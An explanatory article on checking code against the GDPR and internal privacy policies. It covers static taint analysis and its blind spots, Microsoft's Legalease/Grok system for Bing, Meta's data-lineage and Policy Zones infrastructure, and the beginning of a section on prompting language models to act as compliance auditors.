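# Language models as auditors of code against privacy law and company policy

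## What makes a piece of code break a privacy law or a policy?

Most everyday software handles information about its users, and the law limits what companies may do with that information. In the European Union, the main limits come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which was adopted in 2016 and has applied since May 2018. Fines can reach 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Companies also set their own privacy rules for their engineers. Auditing code against either kind of rule has mostly meant a person reading it, and there is far more code than auditors can read. Because the work is expensive, they may have to sample the code at random, as Khedkar (2023) observes in *Static Analysis for Android GDPR Compliance Assurance*.

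Two kinds of automated auditor can do part of this reading. A static analyser examines a program by fixed rules without running it. Khedkar and Bodden (2024), in *Toward an Android Static Analysis Approach for Data Protection*, point out that this method covers every path the program could take, so it can in principle find a leak that happens only after a rare error. A language-model auditor uses a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on a very large body of text and code to predict what comes next, which can answer questions in ordinary language. It takes the code and the rule as input and returns a judgement. For both kinds of auditor, the code alone is often not enough to determine whether a company is breaking the GDPR.

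### What the rules require

The European Union's GDPR, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), governs the processing of personal data, which it defines as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". An identification number or an online identifier counts if someone can trace it to a person, even indirectly. Processing covers nearly anything one can do with data, including collecting, storing, looking up, passing on and erasing it. The duties fall mainly on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to process the data. The company breaks the law, and its code is evidence of what the company does.

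Article 5 requires controllers to process personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently, collect no more than their purposes need (data minimisation), keep the data accurate and secure, and not hold it in identifiable form for longer than necessary. The most important principle for auditing code is purpose limitation, which requires controllers to collect data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and not later process it in a way that is incompatible with them. Controllers must also be able to demonstrate that they follow these principles, so a company's failure to prove its compliance can itself breach Article 5.

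Under Article 6, processing is lawful only if at least one of six grounds applies: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, somebody's vital interests, a public task, or the legitimate interests of the controller or a third party, which count only where the person's own interests and rights do not override them. Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and Article 7 adds that withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. A controller that wants to reuse data for a new purpose, without consent or a law that permits the reuse, must work out whether the new purpose is compatible with the old one. The factors include the link between the two purposes, the context of the original collection and the possible consequences for the people concerned.

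Article 25, on data protection by design and by default, is the closest the law comes to regulating how programmers work. The controller must adopt technical and organisational measures that put the data protection principles into effect, both when it decides how to process data and during the processing itself. The article's example is pseudonymisation, which means replacing identifying details so that nobody can attribute the data to a person without additional information, which is kept separately. By default, the controller may process only the data necessary for each specific purpose. This limit applies to how much data it collects, what it does with them, how long it keeps them and who can access them.

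Article 32 of the GDPR requires security "appropriate to the risk". It mentions encryption, pseudonymisation, the ability to restore data after an incident, and regular testing of the safeguards, but it doesn't list approved ciphers. The controller, and any processor (a firm that handles data on the controller's behalf), must consider the state of the art, the cost, and the likelihood and severity of harm. A safeguard that was adequate in 2018 may therefore be inadequate now, even if the code hasn't changed.

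An internal policy is a rule that a company sets for its own code, such as "never use full IP addresses for advertising". Article 24 of the GDPR requires controllers to adopt data-protection policies where this is proportionate, but lets them decide the content. A policy can be stricter than the law, and breaking it is not in itself illegal. But if a company publishes the rule in its privacy notice and then ignores it, it has misinformed its users and may have breached the transparency principle in Article 5.

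### One line of code and several verdicts

Take a line of Java from an Android app:

```
String deviceId = telephonyManager.getDeviceId();
```

It fetches the phone's hardware number, on most phones the fifteen-digit IMEI, which the user cannot reset. The number singles out one handset and so, usually, one owner, which makes it personal data for anyone who can make that link. Ran, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *GDPR-Bench-Android*, a test collection of privacy violations in Android code, use this line to show why simple pattern-matching is not enough for checking compliance. Consider four situations in which an app runs it:

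- A firm manages its employees' work phones and reads the number so that it can lock a lost one. It has told the staff so. The firm can argue legitimate interests, and most lawyers would probably let this pass.
- A free game shows a plain screen asking whether it may use the number for advertising. The player taps yes, and the game sends the number to an advertising network. Consent covers this, although a regulator might ask, under data minimisation, why an identifier that the player can reset would not do.
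- The player of the same game taps no, and the game reads and sends the number regardless. This is unlawful.
- A payment app reads the number to detect fraud, having explained this and obtained the user's agreement. A year later the marketing department uses the stored numbers to target advertisements, without asking anyone. The line was lawful on the day it ran. The new use very likely breaches purpose limitation, and the breach sits in another program, perhaps by people who never saw the line.

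The game that ignores a refusal has a real counterpart. In December 2022 the French data-protection regulator, the CNIL, fined the publisher Voodoo €3 million over its iPhone games, as it announced in *Mobile games*. Apple provides app publishers with a technical identifier. According to the regulator's statement, which Mobile Dev Memo quotes in *French privacy watchdog to Voodoo Games*, Voodoo read this identifier even when users had refused advertising tracking, and went on processing their browsing habits for advertising, contrary to its own information screen. The CNIL ordered Voodoo to obtain consent for the advertising use within three months or pay €20,000 for each day of delay. It closed the matter in July 2023, according to a second *Mobile games* notice (2023). On the day it fined Voodoo, the CNIL also fined Apple €8 million because, as *Advertising ID* (2023) explains, Apple had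 not obtained French iPhone users' consent before placing advertising identifiers on their phones.

Voodoo was fined under the French Data Protection Act, but the underlying rule comes from a second EU law, the ePrivacy Directive, which covers any reading of information from a device. Article 5(3), quoted in the law firm Hunton's *EDPB Publishes Guidelines to Clarify Scope of EU Cookie Notice*, permits "the gaining of access to information already stored" on a user's device only with consent and after clear information, except where access is strictly necessary for a service the user has asked for. European regulators read this broadly. According to Mondaq's *EDPB reiterates its broad reading of the cookie rule*, collecting data through a programming interface, such as the one behind `getDeviceId()`, counts as access, but only if the information then leaves the device. So an auditor looking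 at the line also has to find out where the device ID goes next. This can be done with taint analysis, a form of static analysis that follows sensitive data through a program.

White reported in October 2026, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that the member states want to remove the consent requirement in specific cases, including audience measurement and the security of the user's device. The European Parliament had not yet agreed on its position. If the change becomes law, some code that needs consent today will no longer need it, even if the code stays the same.

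Google's own rules also restrict the use of identifiers. Since Android 10, an up-to-date app that calls `getDeviceId()` without special privileges gets an error instead of the number, according to the Android Open Source Project's *Device identifiers*. The exceptions are certain preinstalled apps, apps with a phone carrier's authorisation and apps that manage a device for an organisation. The employer in the first example could therefore still run the line, but the game could do so only on an old phone. Game publishers now face the same problem with other identifiers, chiefly the advertising ID, which users can reset. Whether an app may use that ID also depends on the purpose. Under the Google Play policy quoted in Android Developers' *Best practices for unique identifiers*, an app may not use it to profile or target someone who has opted out of personalised advertising, but may use the same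 person's ID to detect fraud. An app on Google Play that uses an identifier for advertising must use the advertising ID, so the game whose player agreed to hand over the hardware number would have its legal ground under Article 6 but would still break Google's policy.

### How much of the answer is in the code

Privacy requirements differ in how much an auditor can learn about them from the program itself, and it helps to sort them that way.

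Some violations are visible in the code. If an app sends `deviceId` to an address that begins with `http://` instead of `https://`, the identifier crosses the network unencrypted and anyone along the route can read it. Article 32 requires only "appropriate" security, but it is hard to imagine a risk assessment that would excuse this. Weak pseudonymisation can also be visible. Khedkar and Bodden warn about hashing, which turns a value into a scrambled string of fixed length, because an attacker can reverse it when there are few possible inputs. In an IMEI, eight digits identify the phone model and one is a check digit. The other six leave an attacker who knows the model only a million numbers to try. If a developer hashes the IMEI and calls the result anonymous, a competent reader can find the mistake without knowing anything about the company.

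Other requirements are only partly visible in code, and the standard example is a consent check before collection. If the app reads the identifier only inside a condition, `if (userConsented)`, an auditor can confirm that the check exists and that no route through the program reaches the identifier without passing it. A game that reads the identifier whether the player taps yes or no fails this test. But the auditor cannot tell from the condition whether the consent was valid. The consent screen may have been unintelligible, or refusing may have taken six taps and agreeing only one. The screen's wording may also come from a server, and Khedkar notes that outsiders usually cannot see an app's server code.

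Code also provides part of the evidence that a company misinformed its users, but an auditor has to compare it with what the company told them. Khedkar and Bodden examined two free planetarium apps, Stellarium and SkyMap, whose developers claimed in both their privacy policies and their Google Play data-safety entries to collect no personal data. The researchers' tool found calls in both apps that collect location and device data, and calls in SkyMap that also collect email addresses and other Google account details. SkyMap's documents also contradicted each other. According to the privacy policy, the app shared anonymous data with Google Analytics, but according to the data-safety entry, it shared no data. These findings are good evidence that the statements were unreliable, but weaker evidence of illegality, because a planetarium app has an obvious use for the phone's location and the researchers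 had not yet traced what happened to the data.

Pieces of code that are harmless separately can break a policy when combined, and an auditor that looks at one file at a time will miss this. The Android guidance describes one database table that holds advertising IDs beside account numbers, and another that holds names and birth dates beside the same account numbers. Anyone with access to both can join them, and doing so without the users' explicit permission breaks Google Play's policy. Removing the account numbers may not be enough, since someone could still match a rare click to a person by its time and the model of phone.

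Finally, compliance with some requirements depends on facts outside the code. Suppose the payment app relies on legitimate interests for its fraud checks. Whether those interests outweigh the user's depends on how much fraud there is, whether a less intrusive identifier would work, and whether many of the users are children, whom Article 6 mentions specifically. Reading the program also won't show whether the company has the contract that Article 28 requires between a controller and its processors, or has done the impact assessment that Article 35 requires before high-risk processing.

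Whether code breaks a privacy law can depend on facts about the company that the code doesn't contain, which limits any auditor, human or model, that sees only the code. Suppose two companies run the same program to collect customer data. One has a serious fraud problem and has properly weighed its interests against its customers', while the other has little fraud and just likes having the data. An auditor that sees only the program has no basis for different verdicts, and a single verdict would be wrong about one of the companies. A more capable model would not solve this, and neither would more precise data tracing. Ran and colleagues stress that a data flow detected by a taint analyser is not in itself a GDPR violation.

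An auditor that also has the privacy notice, the impact assessment and the record of purposes that Article 30 of the GDPR requires most controllers to keep can compare what the company wrote with what its code does. It can then partly check some requirements that it couldn't check from the code alone, but the audit depends on the documents being true.

A company can also have its lawyers weigh the interests once, by hand, and turn the result into an internal policy. For example, the policy might allow only the fraud module to call `getDeviceId()` and forbid anything from that module from going to the advertising service. Much of the appeal of auditing against policies is that checking the code takes no legal judgement. However, the audit only tests whether the code follows the policy. If the lawyers weighed the interests wrongly, every line can comply with the policy while the company breaks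 the law. An audit report that lists no violations covers only the rule the auditor had and the material it could see.

### Counting an auditor's mistakes

An auditor can be wrong in two ways. A false positive, or false alarm, is a report of a violation where there is none. A false negative, or miss, is a real violation that the auditor does not report. Suppose an app contains 10 real violations and an auditor makes 8 reports, of which 6 are correct. The other 2 reports are false positives, and the 4 violations it never reported are false negatives. Researchers usually express this as two ratios. Recall is the share of real violations that the auditor reports, and precision is the share of its reports that are real violations:

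- recall = 6 / 10 = 60%
- precision = 6 / 8 = 75%

Precision and recall mean little on their own. Suppose the 10 violations sit on 10 of the app's 10,000 lines. An auditor that flagged every line would have perfect recall but only 0.1% precision, and one that reported only one obvious `http://` address would have 100% precision but 10% recall. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is even more misleading, because an auditor that never reported anything would be right about 99.9% of the lines.

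False positives waste engineers' time, and after enough of them engineers stop reading the reports. A false negative leaves the violation in place, and Ran and colleagues warn that a single missed violation could do significant financial and reputational damage.

Requirements that depend on facts outside the code distort an auditor's measured recall, the share of real violations it finds. Suppose a codebase has 10 violations, and 2 of them depend on whether a company's legitimate interest outweighs the user's interests. An auditor can only guess at those 2 from the code, so without guessing its recall cannot exceed 80%. If it correctly reports 6 of the other 8, its recall is 60%. But if the people who listed the real violations also had only the code and left those 2 out, the same 6 reports give a recall of 75%, although the auditor is no better at finding violations.

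## How do static analysers check code against privacy rules?

The simplest static analysers search a program's text for suspicious patterns, such as a web address that begins with `http://`. That is enough when the violation is on a single line. But most privacy rules concern where data goes and what happens to it on the way, and a device ID can pass through dozens of functions before it leaves a phone. Taint analysis can follow sensitive data by marking it where it enters the program and tracking the marks to where they end up.

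### Following a device ID

Suppose a mobile game contains this code:

```
1   void onLevelFinished() {
2       String id = telephonyManager.getDeviceId();
3       String level = "7";
4       String message = describe(id, level);
5       if (adsEnabled) {
6           network.send("https://ads.example.com", message);
7       }
8       network.send("https://scores.example.com", level);
9   }
10
11  String describe(String a, String b) {
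12      return "player=" + a + "&level=" + b;
13  }
```

The analyser needs two lists before it can start. One names the sources, the points where sensitive data enters the program, and here it contains `getDeviceId()`. The other names the sinks, the points where data leaves, and here it contains `network.send()`. People have to supply both lists, because nothing in the code makes a device ID look more sensitive than a score. The analyser also builds a call graph, a map of which functions can call which others, so that it can follow line 4 into the function on line 11. It then works through the code:

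1. Line 2 calls a source, so the analyser marks `id`.
2. Line 3 stores a fixed value, so `level` stays unmarked.
3. Line 4 passes both values to `describe`. Inside that function, `a` carries the mark and `b` does not.
4. Line 12 joins them into one piece of text. Part of the text came from a marked value, so the analyser marks all of it, and `message` receives the mark when the function returns.
5. Line 6 passes `message` to a sink. The analyser reports a leak and gives the whole path, from line 2 through lines 4 and 12 to line 6.
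6. Line 8 calls the same sink, but `level` carries no mark, so there is nothing to report.

Suppose another part of the game calls `describe("guest", level)`. A crude analyser that produces one result per function would mark the guest's message too, because `describe` once handled a device ID. A better one analyses the two calls separately. *Where Call Graphs Fall Short* (Islam and Guan, 2026) reports that FlowDroid, a widely used taint analyser for Android, does this and also models the order in which Android starts, pauses and stops the parts of an app.

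### Why a taint analyser should miss nothing

The analyser never runs the game, so it has no value for `adsEnabled` on line 5 and follows both branches. If the publisher has switched off advertising, the reported leak doesn't happen and the report is a false positive. This is called over-approximation because the analyser considers every path that might exist, including some that no run of the program will take.

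A static analysis is sound if its model of the program includes everything the program can really do. Livshits, Vardoulakis and colleagues (2015) explain in *In Defense of Soundiness* that a sound analysis has to over-approximate to stay tractable, and that its precision depends on how well it excludes behaviour that never occurs. Including such behaviour can produce false positives, but an analyser that follows every real path will also find every real leak. A clean report would then prove that no listed source can reach a listed sink. This is why Khedkar hopes that static analysis could one day provide guarantees that are useful in law.

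No practical tool gives such a guarantee for ordinary programs. *In Defense of Soundiness* describes unsoundness as ubiquitous among tools that analyse whole programs with reasonable precision and speed. Researchers publish proofs of soundness, but the proofs exclude language features that are hard to analyse. One such feature is reflection, which lets a program choose a function by name while it runs. According to *Defensive Points-To Analysis*, about 80% of the 461 Java programs in one collection use reflection, so a proof that excludes it does not cover them.

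### Where the analyser loses the trail

Static analysers miss some leaks because their lists of sources and sinks are incomplete. Islam and Guan ran their 2026 tests with a published list for Android 4.2, a version from 2012, so the list cannot contain methods that Google added later. Data that users type in is even harder to classify, because an app may read a date of birth and a search term with the same method, and the analyser needs the text box's label to tell them apart. Khedkar and Bodden built a reference set for this purpose by collecting 350 apps and labelling their input fields and system calls by hand.

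Customer records on a company's servers are usually objects in memory, and a static analyser cannot tell which ones hold personal data without outside information. *Annotation-based Static Analysis for Personal Data Protection* (Hjerppe, Ruohonen and Leppänen, 2020) describes a tool that relies on developers to supply it. A developer writes `@PersonalData` above any class that holds personal data, and uses two other annotations to mark the code that may handle the data and the functions that may receive it. The tool warns about personal data anywhere else, such as on its way into a log file. These rules are easy to check, but the tool misses personal data in any class that nobody annotated.

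Reflection hides calls that are otherwise ordinary:

```
String name = settings.get("method");
Object id = telephonyManager.getClass().getMethod(name).invoke(telephonyManager);
```

If the setting contains the text `getDeviceId`, the second line reads the device ID, even though that name appears nowhere in the program. The analyser could assume the line might call any method, but it would then report so many false leaks that nobody would read them. Most tools ignore such calls or handle only the easy ones.

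An app can download a module after installation, perhaps from an advertising company, and load it at run time. An analyser that has only the installed file cannot check that module. Some tools do not read all the code in that file either. Samhi, Just and colleagues (2024), in *Call Graph Soundness in Android Static Analysis*, found that seven of the 13 tools they tested read only the first of an app's code files, though larger apps have several.

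Android apps also consist of separate components, such as screens and background services, which exchange data through the operating system. Suppose one screen puts the device ID in a message, and a background service reads it and sends it to an advertiser. Neither component calls the other, so a plain call graph does not connect them. The graph also misses calls that Android itself makes. When an app calls `execute()` on a background task, Android runs the app's `doInBackground()` method, which the app's own code never calls. An analyser that does not account for this convention treats the method, and everything reachable only through it, as dead code.

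Samhi and colleagues measured how much code the tools miss for such reasons. They ran the 13 tools on 1,000 recent Android apps, then installed the apps on an emulated phone, sent each one random taps for five minutes, and logged every method that ran. They counted a method as missed if it ran but was absent from a tool's call graph. On the 126 apps that every tool could process, the tools missed 61% of these methods on average. This average likely understates the miss rate for typical apps, since those 126 were probably among the simplest. Three extensions of FlowDroid, meant to recover calls lost to reflection and to messages between components, changed its call graph by well under 10%.

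More precise tools missed more, perhaps partly because of how they build call graphs. A crude algorithm assumes that a call might reach any version of a method that the program's class hierarchy permits. A more precise one works out which objects can exist at that point and keeps only the versions those objects could use. If Android or an outside library created the object, the more precise algorithm may drop a call that really happens. Samhi and colleagues could not determine whether the algorithms or their implementations were at fault.

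Islam and Guan measured how many of the methods that matter for privacy and security appear in the call graph. In the median app, FlowDroid's graph contained 41.1% of the listed sources and sinks that the app had called during a test run. When they compared five tools on the same apps, FlowDroid's median was about 34% for sources and 48% for sinks. A taint analyser cannot start from a source that it considers unreachable. However, these figures do not measure FlowDroid's recall, because Islam and Guan switched off taint analysis, examined only the call graph, and did not check whether any of the missing methods was part of a leak.

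Their results for Gator also conflict with those of Samhi and colleagues. Islam and Guan found that the tool covered a median of about 95% of the listed methods, while Samhi and colleagues found it among the worst at capturing the methods that ran. The two teams counted different methods and adapted the tool differently, so a coverage figure depends as much on the set-up as on the tool. Gator also failed to produce a graph for 322 of Islam and Guan's 1,055 apps, mostly because it ran out of memory. When an analyser crashes on an app, it lists no violations, and a hurried auditor could mistake that for a clean report.

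### Why finding a flow does not settle compliance

Even a taint analyser that never missed a flow would leave much of the legal question unanswered. Khedkar made this argument in 2023 and developed it with Bodden the following year. A flow from a source to a sink may be lawful, as with the game whose player agreed to advertising. An app can also break the GDPR without any flow that a taint analyser would report, because collecting personal data is itself processing. Khedkar cites a study of Android apps in which the data from most sensitive accesses never reached a sensitive sink, so taint tools would not report those accesses.

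*Advancing Android Privacy Assessments with Automation* (Khedkar, Schlichtig and Bodden, 2024) examines Roidsec, an Android app that reads the phone's latitude and adds it to a piece of text. In the traced code, the app does nothing further with the text, so a taint analyser finds no leak. Under data minimisation, though, the obvious question is why the app collects the latitude at all.

Khedkar and Bodden therefore want an analysis that starts at every source of personal data and follows all the paths from it, wherever they lead. The technique is forward slicing, which keeps only those statements of the program that a chosen value can affect. Along each path, the analysis would have to establish several things that taint analysis leaves out:

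- what kind of data it is, because a passport number identifies someone directly, while a postcode does so only in combination with other facts
- whether the app pseudonymises the data on every path, whether it does so before sharing the data, and how easily someone could reverse the method
- what the app does with the data, including whether it combines several indirect identifiers or passes on something that it derived from them

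The results also have to make sense to a lawyer. Khedkar and colleagues proposed a tool called the Assessor View, which would show the same slice as Java code to the developer, as a short structured description to the company's data protection officer, and as a diagram to lawyers. The descriptions use the Data Privacy Vocabulary, a standard set of terms based on the GDPR, so the Roidsec slice becomes a process with the personal data "location" and the operations "collect" and "combine".

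Their examples show that it is still hard to judge legal compliance from code. The Steam app collects an email address and stores it without pseudonymising it, which they treat as a potential violation of Article 25. But the article does not require pseudonymisation in every case, and an app that sends emails needs readable addresses. Another app hashes a phone number, which they count as evidence of compliance, although phone numbers, like IMEIs, are few enough that an attacker can reverse the hash. That app also comes from TaintBench, which Islam and Guan describe as a collection of real malware, so an auditor that looked only for a hash function would have credited a malicious program with protecting data.

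In 2024 the Assessor View was a design, and its creators made the descriptions and diagrams by hand. They expected this step to be hard to automate because most slices from real apps have more than 100 elements. *Visualizing Privacy-Relevant Data Flows in Android Applications* (2025), from the same research group, presents the part for developers, a tool that slices an app from its sources of personal data and displays the result in Java. People still have to judge whether the processing is lawful.

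### How Microsoft checked Bing

Microsoft had already tried dividing the work differently on Bing, its search engine. People wrote the policy in a form that a computer could check, and static analysis only tracked the data. *Bootstrapping Privacy Compliance in Big Data Systems* (Sen, Guha and colleagues, 2014) describes the system, which five people built from scratch and which had been running for over a year.

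Before that, people did the checking through a series of meetings, and each step could take weeks. Lawyers wrote the policy, and "privacy champions" in the product teams interpreted it for developers. Suppose the policy promised that "full IP address will not be used for advertising". A champion might learn in a meeting that the advertising auction used IP addresses to estimate where users were, and suggest dropping the last of the address's four numbers, which barely affects the estimate. Auditors would periodically ask the developers whether the code that shortened the address was still there.

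Legalease, the policy language that Sen and colleagues designed, lets champions write such a promise themselves. A policy is a single clause that either allows or denies something, and each clause can contain exceptions of the opposite kind:

```
clause  ::=  allow  |  deny
allow   ::=  ALLOW attributes  |  ALLOW attributes EXCEPT deny-clauses
deny    ::=  DENY attributes   |  DENY attributes EXCEPT allow-clauses
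```

An attribute is a name followed by one or more values. Bing's version has four: the type of data (`DataType`), the purpose (`UseForPurpose`), the place of storage (`InStore`) and the role of the person with access (`AccessByRole`). The promise about IP addresses becomes:

```
DENY DataType IPAddress
     UseForPurpose Advertising
EXCEPT
     ALLOW DataType IPAddress:Truncated
```

The suffix `:Truncated` records what has happened to the data. Similar suffixes mark data that a program has encrypted, data from users who have opted out, and data close to its deletion date. Applied to three programs, the clause gives these verdicts:

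| Program | Data it receives | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising auction | Full IP address | Denied |
| Advertising auction | Truncated IP address | Allowed by the exception |
| Abuse detection | Full IP address | Allowed, because the clause covers only advertising |

The checker compares the clause with the labels on a program or file. An `ALLOW` clause applies only if it covers everything in the label. A `DENY` clause applies if each value it names overlaps with something in the label, so `DENY DataType IPAddress, AccountInfo` forbids a program from using the two together but not from using either alone. If an exception to a clause applies, the exception overrides the clause.

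The values of each attribute form a hierarchy in which a general term covers the specific ones below it. `IPAddress` sits below `Location` because an IP address reveals a location, so denying `Location` also denies `IPAddress`. Sen and colleagues proved that every combination of policy and label gets exactly one verdict, and that loosening a policy never forbids something it previously allowed. A champion can therefore edit one clause without checking how it interacts with the rest. The researchers used this small language to encode all of Bing's and Google's public privacy promises about stored data as of October 2013.

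### Labelling the data

Legalease works only if the data is labelled. Thousands of people had written Bing's analytics code without labelling their data, and the researchers ruled out asking all of them to do so. Instead, they built a second system, Grok, to infer the labels. Grok draws a graph in which each table column is a point, and an arrow leads from one column to another if the first helps to compute the second. It attaches labels in stages and records a confidence level for each.

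Grok's first stage uses the log of Microsoft's computing cluster, which lists every job, the files it read and wrote, and the person who ran it. The log gives reliable labels for storage and access. Grok infers a job's purpose, with low confidence, from the person's team. For example, a job run by someone on the abuse team probably detects abuse.

Grok infers the type of data in a column by comparing the column's name with a list of patterns, which also produces low-confidence labels. A column called `ClientIP` probably contains IP addresses, and one with "email" in its name probably contains email addresses. But the email pattern also matches `emailResponseRate`, which is a number, and `entityEmail`, which held the published addresses of businesses. One person spent a week going through about 150,000 names and wrote about 40 general patterns, 400 exact matches and 2,500 exceptions.

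Grok then reads the jobs' code and passes the labels along the arrows. If a job copies `ClientIP` into a column called `c1`, then `c1` inherits the label `IPAddress`, even though its name doesn't indicate an IP address. If the job passes the address through a function whose name contains "Encrypt", Grok changes the label to `IPAddress:Encrypted` but gives it low confidence, because it doesn't check that the function encrypts anything.

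Finally, developers confirm selected labels. Grok finds the source file that feeds the largest uncertain region of the graph, and the team asks the file's author what the columns contain. Grok then spreads the answer through the region with high confidence and moves on to the next file. The researchers contacted 12 teams, which checked an average of 18 points each. This was enough to give high-confidence data types to 60% of the graph, about 28 million points a day.

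On an average day, the system processed 77,000 jobs with 1.1 million unique lines of code, of which 21% had changed since the day before. Building the graph took 20 minutes, and labelling four weeks of data use and checking it against the whole policy took another 10. Microsoft could therefore test a proposed policy change within minutes instead of spending months on manual review.

Sen and colleagues also tested Legalease on 12 Microsoft employees, mostly privacy champions with little programming experience. Each read one page of instructions, for 2.4 minutes on average, and then translated nine policy clauses into Legalease in about 14 minutes. Their answers averaged 4.65 on a scale from 1 (incorrect) to 5 (correct). This suggests that people with little programming experience can write the rules, though the test was small, the participants volunteered, and the researchers gave them the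 relevant values to choose from for each clause.

The accuracy of the audits is less clear. The researchers could not estimate how many violations the system missed, because nobody had a complete list of what the data really was. The checker still uses Grok's low-confidence labels, but it ranks violations that depend on them lower. The system also offers little protection against a developer who deliberately misnames a column of IP addresses, and it cannot detect sensitive facts inferred from harmless-looking data.

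### Why the method does not carry over to ordinary code

Bing's data jobs were unusually easy to analyse because developers wrote them in Scope, a language similar to SQL, the standard language for querying databases. A Scope job takes in tables and outputs tables, with no global variables and no data-dependent loops. Developers can add custom functions, but each function can read only the columns it receives and affect only its output column. Grok can therefore assume that every input to a function influences its output without the labels spreading very far.

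Code can reveal information without copying it. If a job selects only the rows where a user is over 65, the resulting list reveals that everyone on it is over 65, even if it has no age column. In Scope, such a condition appears explicitly in the query, so Grok can treat the age column as an input. In a general-purpose language, any `if` statement can reveal information in the same way, and an analyser that marked everything affected by such statements would soon mark most of the program.

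In a language such as Java, a function can also store an IP address in an object that hundreds of other functions share. An analyser that cannot tell exactly which functions read which part of the object must either mark everything read from it or miss real flows. Sen and colleagues expected their method to cause "unmanagable overtainting" in C or Java. FlowDroid uses more elaborate tracking to avoid that problem, but the Android studies show that such tools miss some code as a result.

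Microsoft also had advantages unrelated to the language. All the jobs ran on one cluster, which logged every file they touched, whereas an auditor of a phone app has no log of what happens on the publisher's servers. Lawyers had already worked out the policy, so checking the code required no legal judgement.

### Data tracking at Meta in 2025 and 2026

The nearest successors to Grok are company-wide systems for data lineage, the record of how data moves from one table, log or program to the next. Such a system could catch the payment app's marketing department reusing data that the fraud team had collected. Meta has published detailed accounts of its version. The company originally relied on `if` statements in code and on lists of who could open which dataset, but found that these needed constant auditing and did not scale once a single restriction covered dozens of systems (Meta, 2024).

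Its replacement has two main parts, the first of which finds the data flows. In a post on lineage, Meta (2025) gives the example of religious views that people enter on Facebook Dating, which the company does not allow its other Facebook products to use for personalisation. Static analysis maps where the code could send this information, but it also reports flows in code that never runs. Meta therefore adds Privacy Probes, which sample real requests and compare the values at a source and a sink. If "Atheist" goes in and "Atheist" appears in a log, the flow is almost certainly real. If a list of two religions goes in and the number 2 comes out, the values do not match, so the system marks the pair as low-confidence and passes it to a person. For the data warehouse, where most processing uses SQL, Meta analyses the logged queries, much as Grok did.

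The second part, Policy Zones, blocks flows as they happen. Engineers label a dataset, for example as `MESSAGING_DATA`, and any dataset computed from it must carry restrictions at least as strict. Suppose an analyst writes a query that reads the messaging data and saves the number of messages each user sent. Before the query runs, Policy Zones checks that the label permits the query's purpose and that the output table has the label too. If either check fails, it blocks the query. This avoids some of the difficulty of static analysis, since Policy Zones need not predict every path in advance. However, it protects only the systems that Meta's engineers have connected to it, and connecting them took years.

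Meta (2025) reports that Policy Zones examines tens of millions of data flows a day in its data warehouse, from hundreds of thousands of distinct queries. At this scale, Meta's engineers have run into the limits that Sen and colleagues predicted, because some warehouse jobs contain code in a general-purpose language, which the SQL analysis cannot cover. Where Meta has not yet solved this, it has gone back to keeping the data in separate compartments.

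Labels also spread too far, because everything computed from messaging data inherits its label by default, even a result that no longer reveals anything about anyone. Meta's engineers can remove the label through a procedure called reclassification, which may require a mathematical privacy technique or an expert review. If they remove a label wrongly, all later uses of the data are unprotected.

Meta also gave up expressive policies like Legalease's. Its first rules could describe intricate conditions, but engineers struggled to understand why the system had blocked their work. Meta replaced those rules with simple labels that have no hierarchy, and moved the exceptions into reclassification. Complicated rules inconvenienced few people at Bing, where privacy staff wrote the exceptions and auditors received the report. Meta's rules can block engineers' work, so engineers need to understand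 them well enough to fix the problem.

Marsala (2025), in *Purpose Limitation with Policy Zones*, lists three other designs that Meta adopted and later had to rework, including a single policy for all privacy requirements and a single checkpoint for every request to a data store. Waye (2025), in *Policy Zones*, lists translating privacy restrictions into code as one of the remaining challenges. Meta has published many figures on the size of its system but, in these accounts, none on its precision or recall, so outsiders cannot tell how many forbidden flows still get through.

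Meta's *Scaling Privacy Infrastructure for GenAI Product Innovation* (2025) describes how the company extended lineage tracking to data from its AI glasses, including language model inputs and outputs and the datasets used to train new models. A training job on protected data can start only if all of its datasets are permitted for that purpose.

Companies without Meta's resources can build something similar with existing tools. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the dominant open standard is OpenLineage, a format in which data-processing programs record what they read and wrote. Access-control products such as Apache Ranger can then use these records to apply a table's sensitivity label to everything derived from it. *LINEAGEX* (2025) traces individual columns using only a log of SQL queries, which suits an engineer who is allowed to see the log but not the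 customers' data. Both approaches work best where the processing consists of queries, as at Bing.

By June 2026, Meta's lineage graph had billions of connections, which the company keeps in memory so that software can search them quickly. *Architecting Scalable Data Lineage Graph for Privacy Compliance and Agentic Analysis* (Jha and Aydin, 2026) reports that both compliance tools and AI agents now explore the graph.

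## How does a language model audit code against a rule?

At Bing and at Meta, people had to turn each privacy promise into labels or formal rules before a computer could check code against it. A language model can take the lawyers' original wording and the code as input and produce a written answer. Some developers give the model a rule and a few lines of code, some let it search a whole project, and others use it only to translate the law into a program.

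### One prompt with the rule and the code

The simplest way to audit code is to ask the model a single question. Ran and colleagues gave eight models the same prompt, which assigns the model the role of a GDPR compliance expert, lists the relevant articles with a short explanation of each, and ends with a code snippet. The model must reply with the numbers of the violated articles, such as `5,6,32`, or with `0` if it finds no violation.

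Suppose the snippet is only the line that calls `getDeviceId()` to read a phone's hardware number. A model can recognise that this call reads personal data and that the snippet contains no consent check, so it might well answer `5,6`. That answer is right for the game that ignores a player's refusal but wrong for the employer that manages its staff's phones. The prompt doesn't allow the answer "it depends on whether the app asked for consent", so the model has to guess.

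Other prompts contain a checklist. Abrokwah and Ghaleb (2026), in *How Compliant Are GitHub Actions Workflows?*, audited workflow files, which tell the code-hosting site GitHub how to build, test and release a program. They drew 30 requirements from GitHub's documentation and had to make the vague ones specific. "Proper secrets management", for example, became a rule that passwords must come from GitHub's secret store, never appear in the file, and be available only to the step that needs them. They then turned each requirement into a question to be answered YES, NO or NOT APPLICABLE, and gave the model the whole file. A company could turn its internal privacy policy into a checklist in the same way.

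### Adding the law and earlier cases

A model that relies only on its training may get the law wrong, and it has no access to a company's unpublished policy. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds the relevant law or policy text to the prompt. A program converts every document in a collection into a list of numbers, so that documents with similar content get similar numbers. It converts the code snippet the same way, finds the documents with the most similar numbers and adds them to the prompt. The model then gives its verdict as before.

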